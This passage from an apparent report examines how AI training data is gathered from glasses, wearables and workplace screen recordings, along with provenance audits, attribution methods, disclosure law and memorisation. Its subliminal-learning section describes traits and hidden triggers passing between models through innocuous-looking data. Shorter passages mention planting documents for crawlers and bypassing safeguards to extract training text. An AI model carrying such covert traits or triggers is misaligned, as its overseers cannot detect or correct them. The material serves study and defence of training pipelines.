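Meta at first only referred the newspapers to its terms and privacy policy. It later told Fox News that media stays on the device unless users share it, that contractors sometimes review what users share with the assistant, and that it filters this data to protect privacy. Sama said it knew of no workflow in which staff reviewed sexual content or in which faces remained consistently unblurred. This doesn't quite contradict the workers, who had said the blurring sometimes failed.

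Less than two months after the report, Meta ended the contract, and about 1,108 workers lost their jobs. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama denied this and said nobody had ever notified it of a failure, according to NDTV's *Meta Fires Kenyan Company*. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* adds that the workers had six days' notice and that British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations. Sama began to liquidate in November, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). More than 70 people have sued over annotators seeing their private photos and videos.

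In a letter to Meta on 29 October 2026, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote that the company's own disclosures confirm that it may keep images from its glasses' AI features and use them for training. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* that the senators believe keeping images for training lengthens the time in which somebody could leak or misuse them. They asked when employees and contractors can see the images, when the images enter training, and whether the glasses blur faces and number plates. They asked Meta to answer by 26 November, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*.

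Wearers have some control over what Meta stores, but the people in front of the camera have no setting for this. *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) describes a setting that stops Meta from storing visual data from the assistant, although Meta still keeps voice interactions until the user deletes them.

### Health wearables and phones

A watch or fitness tracker measures all day without needing a trigger. In 2024 Google researchers described a model trained on up to 40 million hours of readings from more than 165,000 people, including heart rate, skin temperature and movement. Nobody could label that many hours by hand, so the researchers hid parts of each recording and trained the model to fill them in. An Apple team trained models on pulse and heart recordings from about 141,000 participants in a health study. Participants in both projects had agreed to research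 use, so consent was handled better than in most cases in this section.

Companies usually remove names and account numbers from such data before training, but people can still be identified, especially when the data includes location. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four approximate locations, each with a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. A running route that starts and ends at the same house can identify the runner without a name.

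Phones also record what people type, and a keyboard needs examples of real messages to learn to predict the next word. Few users would accept a company uploading all their messages, so Google's keyboard was one of the first large products to use federated learning, a training method that leaves the messages on the phone.

### Recorded computer work

Agents that operate computers need examples of people choosing from menus, copying figures between programs and correcting their own mistakes. Some developers buy finished work instead. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The contractor has to judge what a former employer considers confidential,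 and the employer may never know about the upload.

In April 2026, Meta told staff in the United States about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), software that captures their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on a list of approved applications and websites. Meta said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. It promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would use the data only for training, not for performance reviews. According to heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, a spokesman did not explain which data the software would leave out.

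Employees asked about this immediately. The approved list included Gmail, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, advised anyone who was worried not to check personal email on a work computer. He said the project had completed a privacy review of "the usual kind" and that nobody could opt out on a company laptop. Meta did not use MCI in Europe, where privacy and employment law is stricter. One law professor told reporters that such recording might violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and another said American federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers.

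More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would record passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. Meta was laying off about a tenth of its staff at the time. In June it let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption. Meta said it remained confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

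Meta had suspended the programme by 22 June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). A Meta engineer had discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. MCI was still suspended two months later (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Meta said it had not cancelled the programme permanently and that participation would be voluntary if it returned. It has not said whether it trained any model on the data it had already collected.

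### Harms so far and harms people expect

The clearest danger is to bystanders, who, unlike the wearer, cannot accept Meta's terms. In a policy paper of 27 November 2026, Belgium, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Spain warned that people recorded by smart glasses often did not choose to use them and have little practical way to object, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*. If the annotators' accounts are right, strangers have already watched bystanders in private moments. Nobody appears to have shown a model reproducing a bystander from this footage, though models do sometimes memorise training images.

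Screen recordings also capture passwords, customers' records and trade secrets. With MCI, Meta exposed such recordings to its own staff within about two months of starting to collect them, despite a privacy review. It is reasonable to worry that a model trained on them could repeat a colleague's password to a stranger, but the exposure is not evidence that one will. The risk depends on what Meta trained and how, which Meta has not said.

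Device data can also reveal sensitive places. In November 2017 Strava, a fitness app, published a world map of more than a billion of its users' activities. The map showed no names and left out activities that users had marked as private. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that in countries where few local people used the app, the bright lines traced foreign soldiers' running routes and the outlines of military bases. Strava replied that the map showed only activities people had chosen to share, and promised to work with governments on sensitive areas. Later that year the Pentagon barred troops in operational areas from using location features on their devices. The map wasn't an AI model, but it suggests that removing names from each record may not protect secrets that a group's combined records reveal.

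Home layouts raise a similar concern on a smaller scale. A customer trying to steer his DJI vacuum cleaner by remote control found that he could reach about 7,000 others around the world. The server checked that he was a customer but not which vacuum was his. DJI said it fixed the fault with two updates on 10 February 2026. So far the danger has come from poorly protected servers, and a model that could reproduce a particular house's floor plan from its training data is still hypothetical.

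Recorded work can also teach a model unsafe habits, in which case the harm would come from the trained model itself. Training by imitation gives careful and careless demonstrations equal weight. In 2021 Mandlekar and colleagues recorded six people of varying skill steering a robot arm, and found that models trained on the less skilled operators' demonstrations generally succeeded less often. The study measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely. By extension, a robot might reach past a machine guard because the filmed workers did, or an office agent might click through security warnings as busy people do, though neither seems to have been demonstrated in published work. Developers can reduce the risk by grading demonstrations before training, but this takes time they would rather spend collecting more.

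### Can machine readings teach a dangerous skill?

The chemical plant in the accident report, like most plants, would have logged its temperatures, pressures and valve positions every few seconds. These records, called telemetry, might seem to be the most dangerous device data because they come from equipment that can explode.

Models can learn to run equipment from telemetry. In 2016 DeepMind reported that neural networks trained on readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres had helped cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The networks learned how the machinery would respond to a change in its settings. In principle, a model could learn the same about a chemical plant, and someone could use it to choose harmful settings.

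No published experiment seems to have given a general-purpose model a hazardous skill by training it on plant or machine telemetry. Telemetry would probably also contribute less to such a skill than text would, because a plant operates safely nearly all the time and its logs contain few examples of the conditions that lead to an accident. Pressure readings alone do not show what a vessel contains or the reason for its pressure limit. What a model learns from one plant's logs may also be of little use at another, and anyone who wanted to misuse that knowledge would still need access to the controls.

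Researchers have published logs that do include attacks. One well-known set covers eleven days at a small water-treatment plant in Singapore that was built for research. The researchers attacked the plant on four of those days. Others use the set mainly to train software that detects intrusions. The data would show a model how an attack changes the readings, but carrying out an attack on a real plant would take much more knowledge.

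Telemetry is more worrying when it is combined with explanations. A recording of an engineer's screen might show the pressure curve, the manual, the hazard analysis and a message to a colleague about which alarm to ignore. If so, recorded work deserves more attention than raw sensor logs, although this too is a projection.

### Processing data on the device

The simplest protection is for the device to remove sensitive details before uploading anything. Google says the phone paired with its own glasses, on sale from 10 December 2026, covers bystanders' faces before an image reaches its Gemini assistant. It also says it deletes the image immediately afterwards and does not use it for training.

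Covering a face does not hide a voice, a tattoo, a name badge or a bank statement on the table. The Google glasses do not automatically cover faces in ordinary photos and videos, and Google's documentation does not establish that the covering applies when another company's app uses the camera, as Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* points out.

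Meta told an Amsterdam court on 26 November 2026 that its glasses permanently remove faces from images used for AI queries before sending them to its servers. *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (Kulche, 2026) reports that the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond tested the glasses and found perfectly sharp faces in the images they sent. The recording light also stayed off during AI queries. Consumentenbond is suing Meta and submitted the test as evidence, so an independent repetition would be useful. Meta disputes that it processes data unlawfully, and a ruling is due by 24 December. The test examined what reaches Meta's servers and does not show what Meta then trains on. Buyers have no practical way to check such a promise, and challenging this one took a technical investigation.

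### Federated learning

Federated learning sends the model to the data. In the standard version, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017, a server sends the current parameters w to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model a little on its own data and returns its changed parameters, wₖ for phone k. If phone k has nₖ examples and the group has n in total, the new model is the weighted average

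w_new = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_K/n) w_K

where K is the number of phones. If one phone has 300 examples and moves a parameter to 0.8, and another has 100 and moves it to 0.4, the server sets it to 0.7. The process repeats with other phones, and the messages themselves never leave.

The changes can still reveal the messages. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and sentences from gradients, the adjustments that training computes from each small batch of data. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server see only the sum of many phones' changes, but it doesn't prevent the ​model from memorising some of the data, so the finished model may still contain it.

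Federated learning also makes curation harder, because it protects privacy by keeping the developer from seeing the data. The developer therefore cannot remove a dangerous document or a careless demonstration, and has trouble noticing a participant who deliberately sends harmful changes.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

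P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any outcome, here the finished model, can become because one person took part, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. With δ at zero, an ε of 0.1 means an outcome can become at most about 1.1 times as likely, an ε of 1 about 2.7 times, and an ε of 8 nearly 3,000 times. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε has therefore told people very little about how strong the protection is.

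An old survey method shows how this works. Suppose a health app asks whether you have a certain illness. You toss a coin, and on heads you answer truthfully. On tails you toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone with the illness says yes with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from your answer whether you have the illness, but if 30% of a large group say yes, the app can estimate that about 10% have it.

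The usual method of training with differential privacy limits how much each person or example can change the parameters at each step, then adds random noise, which makes the model worse. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2025, had an ε of at most 2, and Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. For VaultGemma the unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a secret that appears in many sequences has much less protection. For glasses the natural unit would be one wearer's footage. People who never agreed to be recorded can then end up with the weakest guarantee, because they may appear in the footage of many wearers. If a shop assistant appears in the footage of ten wearers, each with an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, the combined limit for the assistant is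 an ε of 10, which allows an outcome to become about 22,000 times as likely.

Differential privacy applied during training does not protect recordings before they reach the model. It would not have stopped annotators in Nairobi from watching the footage or Meta's staff from opening the MCI data. It is also designed to let a model learn what many records have in common, so the model could still learn a trade secret that appeared on 500 employees' screens or a hazardous technique explained in a thousand documents.

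## Tracing and disclosing where training data came from

A dataset often has several makers. One group scrapes posts from a forum, another turns them into questions and answers, and a third merges those with two hundred other datasets and uploads the result. A developer who downloads it sees the last uploader's name and perhaps one licence. To find out who wrote the posts and what terms apply to them, somebody has to trace each step back by hand.

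### How the record gets lost

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers that includes lawyers, has traced the origins of thousands of datasets. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. All were fine-tuning datasets, which people assemble deliberately, so they should be easier to document than a web crawl. The researchers looked for any licence that the creators had given to the data itself and compared it with the licence listed on three sites where developers find datasets.

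Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence label. The researchers found a licence for all but 31%, so creators had chosen a licence for most of the unlabelled datasets and somebody had failed to pass it on. Some labels were also wrong. Of the 432 datasets that creators had restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on the accompanying code for a licence on the data.

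The audit's widely quoted error rate of more than 50% counts missing labels as errors. On Hugging Face, about 17% of the datasets had a label that conflicted with what the researchers found. The result also depends on the researchers' disputed choice to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence.

The original source of a dataset's text is harder to trace than its licence. Volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to find these sources, and for 7% of the datasets, the most they could find was that the text came from an undisclosed collection of web pages.

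A second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets, including 95 of speech and 104 of video. Only a quarter of the text datasets had a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, had at least one source with such a restriction. So did 78% of the speech and 99% of the video. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders from crawling it. People had repackaged and relicensed the material without passing on the original conditions.

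AI companies imposed many of the restrictions on text because their models had written it. In 2020, these datasets contained less than 0.1% as much model-written text as text from online encyclopedias, and by 2024 they contained about 10% as much. The model listed most often was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", for 15% of the model-written datasets.

In those cases the creators acknowledged using a model. But if someone generates an article and posts it under their own name, a crawler records the correct address and date and nothing that shows a model wrote the text. The audits couldn't count such cases. DCLM avoids some of them because it excludes web pages collected after 2022, but a developer who wants current text can't do that.

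Mahari and colleagues propose a "data provenance card", a structured list of a dataset's sources, creators and licences that works like a bibliography. When someone merges two datasets, they also merge the cards. This would make data much easier to trace, provided that everyone who repackages a dataset passes the card along. Many repackagers have failed to pass along even a one-line licence.

### Searching a corpus for a model's words

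If the training corpus is available, one can also work backwards from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

The search is this fast because the researchers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half must contain the phrase, and repeats the process on that half. A single list of 4.6 trillion entries would take about 42 steps.

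For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the corpus. An answer of 450 tokens yields many runs, and the program keeps the 23 or so that are least likely to occur by chance. It estimates that likelihood by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in the run, so a long run with unusual words ranks above a common phrase like "at the end of the day". It then fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how well they fit the whole conversation.

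If an OLMo model explained the chemical plant explosion using a sentence from the safety agency's report, OLMoTrace would probably find the report. If the model used its own words, the tool might find only scattered phrases from unrelated pages. Code shows the problem clearly, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after such renaming, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, except on very short passages.

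Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't prove the model learned a fact from that document, since it may have learned it from another one or from many. When they had GPT-4o rate the top document for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82, so the tool usually finds something on the right topic. A match is a reasonable place to start an investigation, and for a direct quotation it may be enough to identify the source.

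### Estimating which documents mattered

Retraining a model without a document and comparing the answers would measure that document's effect directly, but doing this for each of billions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, a statistical method that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining.

Let θ̂ be the trained model's parameters, and θ̂₋ᵢ the parameters it would have had without training example i. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of a particular answer. With N training examples,

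f(θ̂) − f(θ̂₋ᵢ) ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, which is high when the model predicts the example badly. Its gradient, ∇ℓᵢ, is the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest, and ∇f is the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, which is roughly how much moving the parameters that way would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. An example has a large positive influence if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely and raises the loss on the rest of the corpus only slightly.

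For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, learns the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12, so θ̂ is 6, and we want to know how much the 12 affected it. With the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x, H is 1 and the gradient for the 12 is 6 − 12 = −6. Since f is θ itself, its gradient is 1, and the formula gives −¼ × (−6) = 1.5. Without the 12, the average would be 4, so the true effect is 2. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it would be almost exact with thousands of numbers.

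For a language model, even the estimate requires further approximations. H has one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters has an H with 10¹⁸ entries. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) calls the exact calculation infeasible and uses a common approximation known as EK-FAC. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also uses EK-FAC, but only for one type of layer, with a separate block for each layer of that type it covers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) warns that leaving out layers can miss influential text.

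The method also needs the gradient for every candidate document. Calculating these gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much computing as training on it once. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Researchers usually score a sample instead, which may not include the document they are looking for.

The results can be poor even then. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compared EK-FAC with a newer method on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Neither did well at picking relevant texts from a pool of 400, and EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when the researchers repeated it with the same settings. They suspect that the small model and small pool were partly responsible. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025)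 points out that an earlier test of how well influence functions predict the effect of removing an example did not account for this randomness.

Dual-use knowledge is also hard to trace because the same facts often appear in many documents. Each document may get a low attribution score even though together they are the model's only source of information on the subject.

### Closed corpora

Neither method works for someone who can only send questions to a model and has no access to its training data or weights. OLMoTrace searches the training data, and influence functions need both the data and the weights.

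Open weights are of limited help in tracing training data. A researcher who has downloaded them can calculate ∇f for any answer and ∇ℓ for any document they already have. This estimates how much the document would have affected the answer if the developer had trained on it, but doesn't show that the developer did. Finding a model's phrases on today's web doesn't show this either, because a page can be online without being in the training corpus.

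The developer can do both in principle. Liu and colleagues say OLMoTrace can be applied to any model whose provider has access to its full training data, so a company could build such an index and let a reviewer query it.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Even a reviewer who read an entire dataset might miss how it would affect a model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that appears unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

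The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. One model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its standard opening instruction, and in up to 97.9% when training and testing both used an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT.

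In the original experiments, this worked only if teacher and student started from the same base model. A likely reason is that the instruction slightly changes how often the teacher picks certain numbers, and the student adjusts its parameters to imitate those choices. Because the student started as an identical copy, the same adjustment also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction acts on the teacher much like adding one fixed vector to its internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Different models represent "wolf" differently, so a vector that represents it in one model is close to noise in another.

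*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later showed that teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base model, but that the effect is usually tiny when they don't. The experiments used small models that differ in known ways, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, and among those the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When they had different starting parameters and a different order of training data, 19% beat every control, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

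Tang and colleagues also replaced each number in the lists with a randomly drawn one, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. In the first family, the overall frequencies carried much of the trait, and no single line would have looked suspicious to a reader.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and mostly disappeared when the opening instruction in the test differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million. Most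 of the traits were harmless preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites other work in which hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour passed between models in the same way, but these experiments do not show that a detailed understanding of chemistry could pass between them too.

Statistical analysis may reveal traits that reading the data does not. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that traits passed through eight further kinds of task and presents a method for discovering them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait from how fine-tuning changed the student, but this requires the base model.

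Developers could better judge the risk of training on model-written data if they had a record of which model wrote it, because the risk is greatest when that model and the new one share a base model. A record such as "ChatGPT, version unspecified" is not detailed enough to establish whether they do.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the requirement has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers free and open-source models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. If they can't find some of the information for those older models, they must say so and justify the gap.

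The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The six-page template has three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the broad types of data. The second lists the sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, data from users, model-generated data, and any other sources. For crawled pages, developers name the domains that supplied the most content. The third part covers how the developer respected crawler opt-outs and removed illegal content.

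Some developers can disclose less. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template asks for less detail about licensed data. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to describe only the data it added and name the base model. A company that trains a model on another model's output has to disclose only a limited amount. This last exception is unfortunate because training on another model's output is how subliminal learning occurs.

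The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says that the Commission will not audit the content, but can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

In January 2026, before enforcement began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries of training content. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They graded all five against a list of 242 checks in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026).

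| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the document as the summary the Act requires, so the low grades may be for something it never meant to submit. The high grades also need careful interpretation. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data, so the company could fill it in well without revealing much.

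California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses at least twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists several of them: the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information.

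Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. xAI argues that the law violates its constitutional rights to free speech, property and due process, and calls it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). xAI has appealed, and in May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Supporters of the law filed briefs in July. The advocacy group CAIDP expected the appeals court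 to rule before the end of the year, according to its background page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

### What a safety reviewer could learn

Legislators designed these summaries mainly for people who want to enforce their rights, such as authors and people whose personal data a developer has used, rather than for reviewers who want to know whether a new model could help someone cause a chemical accident.

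The EU summary would help a little. If it names a public dataset such as FineWeb, the reviewer can download it and search for the accident report. If it names the models that generated some of the data, the reviewer can check whether the new model shares a base model with any of them. The list of domains might include the safety agency's website or a large archive of engineering papers.

The reviewer still could not tell whether the developer's filters had removed the report. The template covers the removal of illegal content, but accident reports and microbiology textbooks are legal. A developer could fill in every field correctly without mentioning whether it had filtered out anything related to CBRN weapons. AB 2013's published topics don't appear to cover such filtering either.

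More useful questions would be how much of the corpus deals with certain hazardous subjects, what share of it the safety filters removed, and how many dangerous documents they missed in a sample that experts checked. The developer would not have to publish the answers. A reviewer could ask the company these questions in confidence, or query a search index on its computers and receive only the number of matches. This would resemble the tiered access that some researchers propose for sensitive biological data. The EU template requires none of this, but Slaughter and May describe it as a minimum that developers may voluntarily exceed.

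### Why developers keep quiet

Developers' most common argument against disclosure is that it would help competitors. In its lawsuit, xAI says that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The argument has some merit, since two companies can start from the same web crawl and end up with very different models, partly because of what data they chose and how they mixed it. But this is a better reason to keep filtering thresholds and mixing proportions secret than to withhold the list of sources. The Commission says that its template respects trade secrets, according to Shoosmiths' *EU Releases Template for AI Training Data Transparency*. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's writing and personal data as its own trade secret, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply with the California law.

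Lawsuits are probably at least as important. Mahari and colleagues cite growing copyright scrutiny as one reason developers stopped describing their data, and Longpre and colleagues mention that video creators have sued Nvidia and OpenAI over training on YouTube. A company that publishes an honest list of its training data gives potential claimants evidence that its less open competitors withhold. For the claimants, this is a reason to demand disclosure. A duty that applies to every developer at least removes the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose honestly. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces a free-speech organisation's brief in the case, argues that large technology companies control information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

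The security argument against disclosure deserves more attention. An attacker who knows which sites a developer crawls, and when, knows where to plant documents. A search tool like OLMoTrace could also lead someone from a model's vague answer about a dangerous technique to the page that explains it in full, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes private and toxic material in the corpus easier to find. These are good reasons not to put a searchable copy of every corpus online. They apply much less to a summary that names Common Crawl, which attackers already know developers use, and hardly at all to showing the records to a reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential.

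## Private data, illegal images and planted documents in training sets

Researchers who searched public training sets have found passports, working passwords and images of child sexual abuse. A model that has memorised such material can spread it further, but memorisation is hard to measure.

### When a model repeats its training text

A model has memorised a passage when its parameters encode it so specifically that the exact wording gets a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. In the usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it outputs the other 50 exactly.

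In much of this research, the model picks the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), and a single wrong token counts as a failure. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 100% at 49 of 50 steps, but at the other step gives it 45% and a wrong token 50%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, so the test finds no memorisation. But chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, according to their probabilities, so someone who typed in the start of the passage would get the rest word for word in about 45% of attempts.

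Some researchers therefore calculate the probability directly. If the model receives tokens x₁ to x₅₀, the probability that it produces the next 50 exactly is

p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.005, so someone who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly get the passage at least once. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), greedy decoding misses a large amount of text that the probabilistic method finds.

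A word-for-word match doesn't prove memorisation, since a model can complete a standard legal notice without having stored any particular copy of it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes running the same test on similar text that the model was not trained on, as a control. A training passage then counts as extracted only if the model's probability of producing it exceeds a threshold set from those results.

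All these tests look for exact or nearly exact copies of training text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) distinguishes such copying from revealing information about a person, which it does not measure. A model could pass every word-for-word test and still reveal somebody's home address in a newly worded sentence.

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2 using only queries to the model. Some of the passages were rare and sensitive. Later models have more safeguards, but *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers bypassed them on a large scale and extracted training text from commercial systems. As of November 2026, *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still treats such extraction as a practical risk in large production models.

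### Repetition, size and near-copies

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites earlier estimates that models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These estimates may not hold for today's largest corpora. If they did, even at the 0.1% rate a model trained on a corpus the size of FineWeb would memorise about 150 million passages of 100 tokens each.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reviews research in which memorisation consistently increases with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Among similar languages, models also tend to memorise more from those with less text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and snapshots taken during training, and found that much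 of the memorisation happened early.

Repetition increases memorisation, so removing duplicates should reduce it. But the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models can also piece a passage together from partly overlapping near-copies, which a deduplication program may keep because no two are similar enough. FineWeb, whose developers judged deduplication mainly by test scores, can also contain dozens of copies of a page that stayed online for years. Those copies may not lower a model's test scores, but they make it more likely to memorise a phone number on the page.

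### Personal documents in CommonPool

CommonPool is a public research dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. It consists of links to the images, which an accompanying program downloads. Its curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much. In April 2025 they downloaded the official small version, a random 0.1% of the dataset, and used software to read any text in the images and flag possible personal details. The software raised many false alarms, so they checked the flagged items by hand before counting them.

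The data included credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

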